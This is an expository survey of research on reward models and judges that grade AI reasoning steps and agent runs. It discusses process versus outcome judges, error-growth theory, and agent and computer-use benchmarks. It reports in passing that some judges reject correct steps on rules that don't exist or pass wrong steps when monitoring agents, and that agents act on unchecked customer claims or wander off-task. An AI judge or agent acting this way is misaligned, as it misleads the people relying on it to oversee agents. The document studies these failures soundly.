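Lightman and colleagues found that step labels produced better judges than whole-solution labels, but mostly in mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in fourteen subjects, including law, history and health, and found no advantage for step grading.

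### Four judges built from the same models

Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of judge. Two are classifiers, which read a solution and output numbers directly. The whole-answer classifier is an ordinary outcome reward model, and the step classifier is a process reward model that uses the minimum rule.

The other two are generative, meaning they write out their checks before giving a verdict. The generative whole-answer judge ends with "yes" or "no" on whether the answer is correct. The generative step judge marks each step, stops at the first one it marks wrong, and then gives a "yes" or "no" on the solution. For both, the score is the probability of "yes", averaged over 10 or 16 written checks.

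In each comparison, all four judges started from the same base model, which had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained them on PRM800K. For the fourteen subjects, they used 84,098 solutions to 5,750 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from the dataset built for *VersaPRM*. The whole-answer labels came from the answer key, and the step labels came from a language model.

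In mathematics, the step classifier generally beat the whole-answer classifier, as earlier work suggests. The smaller whole-answer classifier did worse than taking the most common answer. Both generative judges were better than the classifiers at choosing solutions, and the one that graded whole answers was slightly better than the other.

The next table covers the fourteen subjects. It gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a right answer from 16 solutions.

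| Model that wrote the solutions | Most common answer | Whole-answer classifier | Step classifier | Generative whole-answer judge | Generative step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

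The generative whole-answer judge did best in every row, and the two classifiers were always within a point of each other. Lee and colleagues call the generative step judge "not competitive", which seems too harsh because it beat both classifiers in the last two rows.

The best judge was also the slowest, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.031 for the generative step judge and 0.0005 for either classifier. Lee and colleagues caution that they tested only tasks with checkable answers, so the ranking may not hold for open-ended work.

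### Solutions that err and then recover

Developers usually train step judges on the assumption that every step after a mistake is also wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes this true by definition. It labels the whole solution up to each step, rather than the step alone, so every label after an error reflects that error.

But a model can correct a mistake in a later line. In the earlier five-line solution, which wrongly arrived at a numerator of 7, the model might add a sixth line, "Check: 7/14 is not 2/5, so line 4 must be wrong," then correct line 4 and reach 14. If the judge gave line 4 a score of 0.30, the minimum can't rise above 0.30, whatever the model writes next. The product can't rise either, because each new score is at most 1.

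Lee and colleagues tested the four judges on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which make up 15.3% of the dataset. Both step judges did especially badly. When the base model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the whole-answer judges improved and the step judges got worse, possibly because larger models learn the assumption in their training data more thoroughly.

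This test favours lenient judges, because all its solutions have right answers and a judge that accepted everything would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of solution to measure how often judges find the wrong step, so a rejection that counts as a failure in this test counts as a success in theirs.

Also, not all of these solutions are recoveries. ProcessBench marks only the first wrong step, so the group includes solutions whose mistake didn't affect the answer.

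The whole-answer judges used the earlier steps of a solution and did not just recognise its answer. When Lee and colleagues kept each solution's last step but replaced the others with steps from different solutions, the judges' scores dropped sharply.

Other research suggests that models recover from errors less often than they appear to. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that when a reasoning model's first step is wrong, its final answer usually is too. According to *FoE* (2026), later "corrections" often change the wording but keep the wrong value or assumption. A judge that trusted every apparent correction would therefore accept some wrong answers.

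*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) improves step labels by having a language model read the rest of the solution and mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. This helps a judge find the mistake, but someone still has to decide whether the repaired solution should pass.

### Why errors in a product grow with length

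Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for step judges to do worse on long solutions. As in conditional reward modelling, the step judge estimates u(t), the probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are, and multiplies its estimates over all T steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-error on the whole = δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(T)

Here δ(t) is the logarithm of the judge's estimate for step t minus the logarithm of u(t). Each δ(t) has a systematic part and a random part. The theorem makes three assumptions about the random parts:

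1. Their average variance is at least σ².
2. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated.
3. Nearby errors can partly cancel, but only to a limited extent: their covariance is at least −ρ, and σ² is greater than 2kρ.

It follows that

expected squared log-error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

The squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Independent errors partly cancel, but their typical sum still grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose the log-errors on single steps are independent, with no systematic part and a standard deviation of 0.05. The typical log-error is 0.1 after four steps, which puts the judge's probability off by a factor of about 1.1, and 0.5 after a hundred steps, which puts it off by a factor of about 1.6. If the judge also errs in the same direction on every step, the error grows faster.

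For whole-answer judges, Lee and colleagues give an upper bound:

expected squared log-error ≤ τ² + β²

They describe this bound as independent of length, but that is mostly an assumption. They assume that τ², the limit on the variance, doesn't depend on length, and nothing in the proof stops β², the average squared bias, from being larger for longer solutions. A whole-answer judge also has to assess a hundred steps, and if it makes a small error about each, its total error could grow just as fast.

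The result for step judges also has a gap. It requires random error in the scores of a given solution, but a trained classifier gives that solution the same scores every time. The variance is therefore zero unless it is computed across the different judges that repeated training might have produced.

The theorem also describes a different aggregation rule from those in the main experiments, where the step classifier used the minimum step score and the generative step judge's score came from its final "yes" or "no". Errors don't add up under the minimum. If no step's log-error exceeds 0.1, the judge's lowest score is within 0.1 of the true lowest value on the log scale, however long the solution is. A longer solution gives the judge more chances to score some step far too low, but the resulting error grows more slowly than a sum of errors would.

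Lee and colleagues selected solutions by the product of their step scores and by the minimum, and the results differed by less than half a percentage point for each of the five models that wrote solutions. If multiplying scores did serious damage, selecting by the product should have given worse solutions. Selecting by the average gave the worst results for four of the five models.

The proof assumes that if the last step is correct, all the earlier ones are too. This rules out recoveries, where an answer makes a mistake and later corrects it, so the theorem can't explain why step judges handle them badly.

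Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14–162, and found that both step judges' accuracy at predicting right answers fell considerably more with length than the whole-answer judges' did. Across subjects, they also correlated the average number of steps with each judge's gain over the most common answer. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative step judge, −0.06 for the step classifier, 0.32 for the whole-answer classifier and 0.40 for the generative whole-answer judge. With only fourteen subjects, correlations weaker than about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. Only the generative step judge's correlation is stronger than that, and this judge doesn't multiply step scores.

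### Noisy labels and missing long examples

Two features of the training could also explain the step judges' poor results outside mathematics.

The first is label noise. The model that labelled steps in the fourteen subjects had instructions to mark a step as bad if it was wrong, off-topic or hard to verify, so a correct step could be labelled bad. To measure how much noise matters, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The step classifier's accuracy was very sensitive to these flips, and the generative step judge's was less so.

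A different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also relabeled the steps in the fourteen subjects, replacing about 60% of the labels. On solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the step classifier improved from 65.6% to 66.6%. This put it about a point ahead of the whole-answer classifier (65.4%), as in mathematics, but still well behind the generative whole-answer judge (70.0%). If the new labels were more accurate, label noise accounts for about a quarter of the step classifier's original gap with the generative judge. If they were just as noisy, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of noise.

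The second problem affects the generative step judge. Its training examples are checks written by another model, and Lee and colleagues kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels. A check for a whole-answer judge needs only one matching verdict, while a check for a step judge must match on every step up to the first error, which is harder for long solutions.

Filtering kept 51% of the whole-answer checks and 28% of the step checks. In engineering, where the shift in length was greatest, it kept 37% and 13.5%. The generative step judge therefore trained mostly on shorter solutions than those in the test, and it tended to gain less in subjects where this mismatch was larger (a correlation of −0.63).

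This evidence is weaker than it looks because long solutions may themselves cause a large mismatch, so the correlations with length and with mismatch may reflect the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also tried a looser filter that kept 45.5% of the step checks. It reduced the mismatch by about a third, but the judge's score rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%.

The comparison between the two classifiers is the cleanest test of grading by steps because it involved no filtering. The classifiers nearly tied, even though only the step classifier had noisy labels. The generative judges differed in their labels, in which examples survived filtering and in whether they stopped at the first error, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap between them.

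### Questions about tables

Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, studied step judges on questions about tables. The steps in solutions to these questions are often only loosely connected. For example, a model may count the drivers in one racing team, then start a new count for the next.

Tang and colleagues tested judges on WTQ, TabFact, CRT and SciTab, and had trained their own judges on questions from only the first two. To measure step accuracy, they graded by hand 1,916 steps from 300 solutions. They also measured how often each judge chose a right answer from eight solutions, using the average step score. GenPRM, their strongest step judge, writes and runs code to check each step.

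| Judge | Measure | WTQ | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only step judge, 7B | Steps | 81.1% | 80.4% | 71.6% | 74.7% |
| | Answers | 62.9% | 88.4% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| GenPRM, 7B | Steps | 91.4% | 90.1% | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| | Answers | 66.1% | 90.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Prompted model, 32B | Steps | 90.3% | 88.6% | 81.6% | 84.8% |
| | Answers | 67.9% | 91.5% | 55.5% | 64.6% |
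| Most common answer | Answers | 64.9% | 88.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% |

GenPRM was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the text-only judge on SciTab's steps, but it picked the right answer only 0.6 points more often. It matched or beat the larger prompted model on steps in three of the four datasets, but picked the right answer less often in all four. On CRT and SciTab, it was less accurate than taking the most common answer.

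Tang and colleagues conclude that step verification correlates only weakly with answer accuracy. This is true of solutions, since those with higher average step scores weren't reliably more likely to have right answers. But judges that were more accurate on steps also tended to choose more right answers. Across the six judges with both measures, the correlation was at least 0.75 on every dataset. Step accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to which judge to use, though six judges is a small sample.

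Two of their examples show how this can happen. In one, the question was how many racing teams had at least three drivers. The solution counted the drivers in each team correctly and listed five teams, but gave the total as four. Seven of its eight steps are correct, so a perfect step judge would give it an average of 0.875 even though its final answer is wrong.

The other question was whether the politician Anastasiades had a larger lead in a poll of February 1, 2013 or in one of December 3, 2012. The solution used figures from the wrong polls and compared him with the wrong rival, but correctly concluded that the February lead was larger. Human graders marked four of its five steps wrong, for an average step score of 0.2.

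The minimum would fix the first case by rejecting the solution. It wouldn't fix the second, because the solution really does contain wrong steps.

Tang and colleagues also checked 100 solutions from each dataset for correct steps that came after wrong ones. They found them in 14% of solutions for WTQ, 19% for TabFact, 37% for CRT and 50% for SciTab. The usual training assumption that no correct step follows a wrong one therefore often fails, even when the earlier error is never corrected, because a step that starts a new topic can be right whatever came before it.

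They suggest that loose links between steps probably explain the weak correlation, but they didn't test this directly. The two datasets with the most mixed solutions are also the two they hadn't trained their judges on, so unfamiliar questions may be part of the reason.

### When steps carry information about the whole

A wrong step is good evidence of a wrong answer if later steps rely on it and don't correct it. Lee and colleagues' results involve errors that may be corrected, and Tang and colleagues' involve errors that the answer may not depend on. In both cases, even a perfect step judge would reject some solutions with correct answers.

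ProcessBench shows how large this effect can be. If every wrong answer results from a wrong step, a judge that grades every step correctly and rejects any solution containing a wrong one would reject all the solutions with wrong answers. It would also reject 3.5% of those with right answers on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest set. Its discrimination between right and wrong answers would be 0.97 on the grade-school problems and 0.48 on the hardest set.

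A developer can estimate this limit before training a judge by grading the steps of a few hundred solutions by hand and counting how many solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. If many do, more accurate step grading will do little to help choose right answers. A judge that considers how steps relate may do better. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a step judge to assess whether each step is coherent with its context, instead of whether it is correct in isolation, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics.

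The limit matters less to someone who will use the reasoning as well as the answer. The solution about Anastasiades named the right poll but gave his lead as 21.0 points instead of the correct 18.6.

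## Twenty judges on tool-using agents

A wrong line of mathematics can be crossed out, but an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone notices its mistake. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well judges grade the steps of such agents and the outcomes of their runs. Five language models each attempted 200 tasks, which gave 1,000 trajectories. The tasks came in equal numbers from four existing benchmarks:

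- HotpotQA, with questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia
- GAIA, with harder research questions that require searching the web and reading files
- BFCL, with tasks that require several rounds of calls to software functions
- τ²-Bench, with simulated customers who need help from a support agent

People labelled all 8,509 steps, where a step is one message from the agent and may include a tool call. Twenty language models then judged the same trajectories. Each judge read a whole trajectory, then in a single reply discussed its steps, labelled each one and gave a verdict on the outcome.

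### Labelling a run

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Reasonable steps that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be down, get 0. This avoids penalising agents for exploring, which they often have to do before they know what will work.

Under an error-propagation rule, every step that depends on an earlier mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something that doesn't depend on it.

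In one run, an airline customer with a delayed flight says she is a Gold member and demands the maximum compensation. The table shows the labels that people and two judges gave the agent's steps.

| Agent's step | People | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greets the customer | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Asks for her user ID, booking and flight date | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Looks up the flight, which is delayed | +1 | +1 | +1 |
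| 4. Offers her $50 as a Gold member, without checking her status | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5. Looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6. Points out the discrepancy and asks for proof and flight details | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 7. Transfers her to a human colleague, with a summary | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 8. Tells her about the transfer | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Outcome | +1 | +1 | −1 |

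The −1 stops at step 4 because the agent then checked her profile. If it had issued the $50 certificate based on her claim alone, that step would have been wrong too.

Gemini labelled seven of the eight steps correctly and got the outcome right, but it missed the only mistake. GPT-5.2 found the mistake but labelled only five steps correctly and got the outcome wrong. Which judge did better depends on whether the developer cares about steps, first errors or outcomes.

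Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (a kappa of 0.767), then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. The final labels matched each model's suggestions 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the labellers were not simply copying the suggestions.

### What the labels reveal about outcomes

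Under the propagation rule, a step's label can depend on earlier mistakes as well as on the step itself. One early mistake can determine the labels of a dozen later steps, and an uncorrected mistake tends to make the remaining labels in a failed run −1. Step labels are therefore more informative about outcomes than grades for single actions would be, though many steps in failed runs are correct.

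| Dataset | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 62.6% | 27.1% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 31.9% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 48.0% | 47.3% |

The share of correct steps is also a poor way to compare agents. The smallest agent, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it tended to give up early, before it could make more mistakes.

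Under the grading instructions, a step gets +1 if the agent does something specific that the user asked for, even if the step departs from the overall objective. A run could therefore fail without containing a step labelled −1.

### Rankings carry over better than levels

Judges that labelled more steps correctly also tended to judge more outcomes correctly, with a correlation of 0.814 across the twenty judges. Step accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy at locating the first error. A judge was correct on this second measure if it placed its first −1 on the same step as people did, or gave no −1 when there was no mistake.

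The next table gives overall scores for seven of the judges. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before they answer.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 42.1% |
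| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Even the best judge, which labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, was wrong about the first error in a third of runs. The gap between step accuracy and first-error accuracy also varied by judge. Gemini 3 Flash without thinking was second best at labelling steps but the worst of the nine commercial judges at finding first errors. On BFCL, it labelled 77.6% of steps correctly and found 40.8% of first errors, compared with 71.6% and 58.0% for GPT-5.2-Chat.

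Some of the judges did worse than a constant guess, or only slightly better. The published shares of each label imply that a judge that gave every step +1 would be right on about 63% of steps, and eight of the twenty judges did worse than that. Because 52.8% of the runs failed, a judge that always predicted failure would judge 52.8% of outcomes correctly. Fan and colleagues point out that some Llama and Qwen models judged about 57% of outcomes correctly but had very different step accuracy. Their outcome accuracy was only about four percentage points higher than that of always predicting failure.

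### What a correlation of 0.814 supports

The correlation is good evidence that a much better step judge will also be a better outcome judge. It is less useful for choosing between two similar judges. Suppose outcome accuracy rises in a straight line with step accuracy, with normally distributed scatter around the line. The chance that the better step judge is also the better outcome judge then depends on

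z = r × gap / (s × √(2 × (1 − r²)))

Here r is 0.814, the gap is the difference in step accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of step accuracy across the judges, about 11 percentage points. A gap of 10 points gives z = 0.90, or a chance of 82%. The chance falls to 67% with a gap of 5 points and to 54% with a gap of 1 point.

The wide range of judges also strengthens the correlations. Across all twenty, the correlation between step accuracy and success at finding first errors is 0.90, but among the nine commercial judges it is only 0.59. The lower figure depends heavily on individual judges, falling to 0.16 without the thinking version of Gemini 3 Flash and rising to 0.93 without the ordinary version. The twenty judges also come from only six model families, and several are the same model with thinking switched on or off, so they provide less evidence than twenty unrelated judges would.

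Each judge wrote its step labels and its verdict on the outcome in the same reply, so a single mistake, such as misreading the airline's policy, could make both wrong. The correlation might be weaker if the labels and the verdict were requested separately. The correlation also doesn't test any of the usual rules for combining step labels into a verdict, since the judges gave the verdict themselves.

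Researchers do choose judges by their accuracy on steps. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses the same three labels and a similar propagation rule. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with human step labels, and the researchers chose it to analyse failures on a large scale. GPT-5.4 came second on step labels, but a much faster Qwen model matched it at naming the type of error.

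### General ability and training

General ability could explain much of the correlation. A large commercial model is better than a 3-billion-parameter one at almost everything, so it would score higher on both steps and outcomes even if the two skills had little else in common.

However, judging is at least partly a separate skill from solving problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares how well models solve mathematics problems with how well they find errors on ProcessBench. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more problems than a 4-billion-parameter one trained as a judge, by 86.7% to 80.8% on one competition and 74.2% to 54.6% on another. But the smaller model was better at finding errors, scoring 85.2 to the larger model's 80.3.

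The smaller model led because it had been trained as a judge. This training raised its error-finding score from 60.3 to 85.2 but improved its results in the two competitions by less than two points.

The training rewarded only correct verdicts on outcomes. In three models, outcome accuracy and step grading generally improved together during training, with correlations of 0.78 to 1.00. The table shows how often judges found the first error in agents' runs before and after this training.

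| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The gains were uneven. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 17.2 points on GAIA but got 3.2 points worse on HotpotQA. Better judging of outcomes also improved the judging of steps less than it did in mathematics. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence, so a judge can get better at judging outcomes without finding a wrong step.

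In mathematics, one older model kept getting better at grading outcomes while its step grading peaked early and then got worse. It may have learned to recognise solutions that fail without learning to locate the errors in them. So a developer who trains a judge on outcomes can't assume that its step labels are improving too.

### Wrong steps that pass and correct steps that don't

Fan and colleagues found that the best commercial judge and the best open-weight judge, Qwen3-30B, both gave +1 too often. The bias was stronger in Qwen3-30B. This error is dangerous in a judge that monitors agents, because nobody will investigate the wrong steps it passes.

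Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and judges usually mistook them for correct ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the label's ambiguity. The usefulness of a search, for instance, may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. But neutral steps make up only about 5% of the total, so mislabelling them can account for at most about 5 of the 18 points by which the best judge fell short of perfect step accuracy.

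Judges also rejected correct steps, sometimes based on rules that didn't exist. At step 6 of the airline example, GPT-5.2 misread the agent's request for flight details as a promise of compensation.

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested five newer judges on 30 of the benchmark's runs. They took one wrong step and one earlier correct step from each run, and asked the judges whether each step was a mistake. The judges saw either the run up to that step or the whole run. The table gives the number of steps, out of 30, that each judge flagged in both of two attempts.

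| Judge | Wrong steps, run so far | Correct steps, run so far | Wrong steps, whole run | Correct steps, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 7 | 16 | 4 |

When the judges saw only the run so far, they were almost equally good at catching wrong steps and differed mainly in how often they raised false alarms. Seeing the rest of the run reduced false alarms for four of the five, though Claude Sonnet 5 also caught fewer mistakes. The people who labelled the steps had seen the whole run, so a judge that monitors an agent in real time has to match their labels with less information.

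Xia and colleagues also found that the software that originally prepared these runs for the judges had mistakenly left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps appeared blank. When shown the run so far, GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged 22 of the wrong steps, two more than when it could see the calls, but it also flagged 23 of the correct ones. Judged by detection rate alone, it would have seemed to work better without the tool calls.

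### Choosing among eight runs

Fan and colleagues also compared four methods of choosing among eight attempts at each GAIA task. One takes the first attempt that the judge calls successful. Two others take the attempt with the most steps labeled +1 or with the highest share of them. The combined method keeps the attempts that the judge calls successful and then uses the step labels to choose among them.

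| Judge | Outcome verdict | Highest share of +1 steps | Most +1 steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 50.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 37.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 41.5% | 43.4% |

The combined method beat the outcome verdict alone for every judge, so the step labels added useful information. The share of +1 steps worked better than the count, probably because a count favours long runs. On GAIA, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0.

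The gains are small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so Gemini's improvement from 56.6% to 58.5% would be a single task. Taking the most common answer gave 49.1%, and only three of the judges beat that with the combined method. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4% of tasks.

Judges that graded steps more accurately didn't always make better choices either. On GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 73.8% of steps correctly, compared with 60.2% for DeepSeek's thinking version. Yet the two did equally well when they chose by the share of +1 steps, and DeepSeek did better with the combined method.

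## Judging agents that operate a computer

Some agents use a computer by looking at screenshots and then clicking, scrolling or typing. Their judges are given the screenshots and a log of the actions, and must infer from these what happened to the files and programs. For example, an edited document can look finished in a screenshot even though the agent never saved it.

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), judges labeled every step of an agent's run, while in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), judges gave a single verdict on each run.

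### Steps, subgoals and tasks

OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks, which its developers split into 2,814 subgoals, or 9.2 per task on average. In one example from the human labellers' instructions, the task is to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name, which makes four subgoals. Each subgoal depends on the ones before it, because Wang and colleagues dropped tasks whose parts were unrelated.

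The agents' runs averaged 55 steps. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. Each task took 5 to 20 hours to label, and the dataset has 67,264 labels.

The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. Wang and colleagues ran each at six levels of reasoning effort, making 18 settings. The judge received the whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. The table shows six of the settings and, for comparison, how well two people agreed when they labelled the same runs independently.

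| Judge | Steps | Subgoals | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Sol, maximum effort | 82.0 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Sol, no reasoning | 74.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| Terra, maximum effort | 80.9 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| Luna, maximum effort | 75.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Luna, high effort | 72.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Luna, low effort | 70.6 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

### Why the larger units score higher

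Every judge scored higher on subgoals and tasks than on steps, but the three columns use different measures.

The step score is the average of four macro-F1 scores, one for each kind of label. Macro-F1 gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one. At maximum effort, Sol scored 97.0 for identifying the subgoal and 94.3 for completion, but 74.7 for progress and 61.9 for feasibility. It labelled the subgoal infeasible too rarely, at 5.1% of steps compared with 15.3% for people. The subgoal score uses only the completion labels, so it doesn't measure progress or feasibility, the judge's two weakest skills.

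The subgoal score is the share of subgoals that the judge correctly marks as done or not done. The judge is taken to have marked a subgoal as done if it credits any step with completing it, even if it picks the wrong step. If the agent adds the slide at step 12 and the judge credits step 13, the judge has mislabelled two steps but got the subgoal right. The agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals, so a judge that marked every subgoal as done would score 65.3.

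This way of combining labels is the maximum rule applied to completion. One wrong completion label is enough to credit work that the agent never finished, so extra steps give a judge more chances to make this error, just as they give it more chances to raise a false alarm under the any-flag rule.

Task progress is the share of a task's subgoals that the agent completed. The score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the judge's figure and the human figure. Opposite mistakes cancel out, so wrongly crediting one subgoal and wrongly denying another leaves the progress figure unchanged. This helped Sol run without reasoning, which scored 83.8 on subgoals and 86.5 on task progress. At maximum effort, Sol got only 5.9% of subgoals wrong, but its progress figures were off by 7.0 points on average, which suggests that its mistakes within a task were mostly in the same direction.

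### Rankings across eighteen settings

Across the 18 settings, the rank correlation between step scores and task scores is 0.91. Like the correlation in AgentProcessBench, this supports using step scores to tell strong judges from weak ones. However, the settings use only three models, all from one family, and much of the correlation reflects differences between those models.

Within a single model, the correlation between step and task scores is 1.00 for Sol, 0.81 for Terra and 0.14 for Luna. With low effort, Luna scored 2.3 points worse on steps than with high effort but 4.1 points better on tasks. Step scores differed by no more than 0.6 points between repeated runs in early experiments, so the difference on steps is probably real. A developer who used step scores to choose between these two settings would pick high effort, which costs more and is less accurate on tasks.

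This is partly because high effort mainly improved the labels that the task score ignores. On completion, the two settings scored almost the same, at 86.5 for high effort and 87.0 for low. The remaining gap may come from how Wang and colleagues score completion. They count a step's completion label only if the judge's other labels for that step are correct. If one of those other labels is wrong, a wrong completion label can still lower the subgoal and task scores without affecting the step score.

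### How reliable is a full pass?

The benchmark's main score for an agent is the share of tasks in which it completed every feasible subgoal. With Sol at maximum effort as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (76.7%), Claude Sonnet 5 (76.4%) and Claude Opus 5 (75.7%).

Wang and colleagues consider the judge an adequate substitute for people because it gets 94.1% of subgoals right, close to the 95.6% that a second person gets right. But the headline figure depends on all the subgoals in a task. If errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in 57% of tasks with the average 9.2 subgoals (0.941^9.2), and two people would agree on every subgoal in 66%.

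The actual share of tasks in which the judge gets every subgoal right depends on how its errors are spread across tasks. An error rate of 5.9% on 2,814 subgoals means about 166 errors. If each were in a different task, 166 of the 305 tasks would contain one, and the judge would get every subgoal right in the other 46%. If the errors were concentrated in a few long tasks, that share would be above 90%.

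The judge's errors probably cluster somewhat because the subgoals depend on each other. A judge that fails to notice that the agent opened the wrong presentation may also credit the new slide, the title and the saved file. The agents' failures cluster strongly. According to the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7% of feasible subgoals. It completed every subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, compared with the roughly 27% expected if its failures were independent.

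The verdict on a task can also be right when some of the subgoal verdicts are wrong. If an agent leaves three subgoals unfinished, the judge correctly fails the run as long as it marks at least one of them as unfinished. But if the agent has finished every subgoal, a single wrong verdict fails a successful run.

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the judge's overall pass or fail verdicts match people's, in either the main text or the appendices. They could calculate it from the labels they already have. Until someone does, small differences between agents mean little, including the two-point gap between first and fourth place, which amounts to six tasks.

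### What completed subgoals leave out

A list of subgoals doesn't cover everything an agent does. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal. The any-step rule could also count work that the agent later undoes. If the agent adds the slide and then deletes it by accident, the earlier completion label still counts.

An agent can also do everything right and still fail because a website blocks it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge built at Microsoft that grades execution and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before adding it to the basket gets full marks for execution and fails on outcome. On 597 web runs by a GPT-5 agent, the judge passed 63.5% on execution and 39.9% on outcome,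 so it rated at least 23.6% of the runs as well executed but unsuccessful. A developer who used good execution as a sign of success would accept all of these runs.

### One verdict per run

OSReward tests judges only on whether a run succeeded. It has 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and 43% of them succeeded. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled the 25% of runs where the three disagreed. Each of the 27 judges received the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole run, but only the last five screenshots.

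Sun, Cheng and colleagues also picked out a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human labellers had disagreed. They chose the set so that 70% of its runs were failures. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard set | Detection rate, hard set | False-alarm rate, hard set | Discrimination, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 70% | 30% | 0.39 |
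| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 68% | 34% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44% | 14% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 58.5% | 44% | 8% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 77% | 70% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 31.4% | 3% | 2% | 0.00 |
| Rejects every run | 56.8% | 69.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

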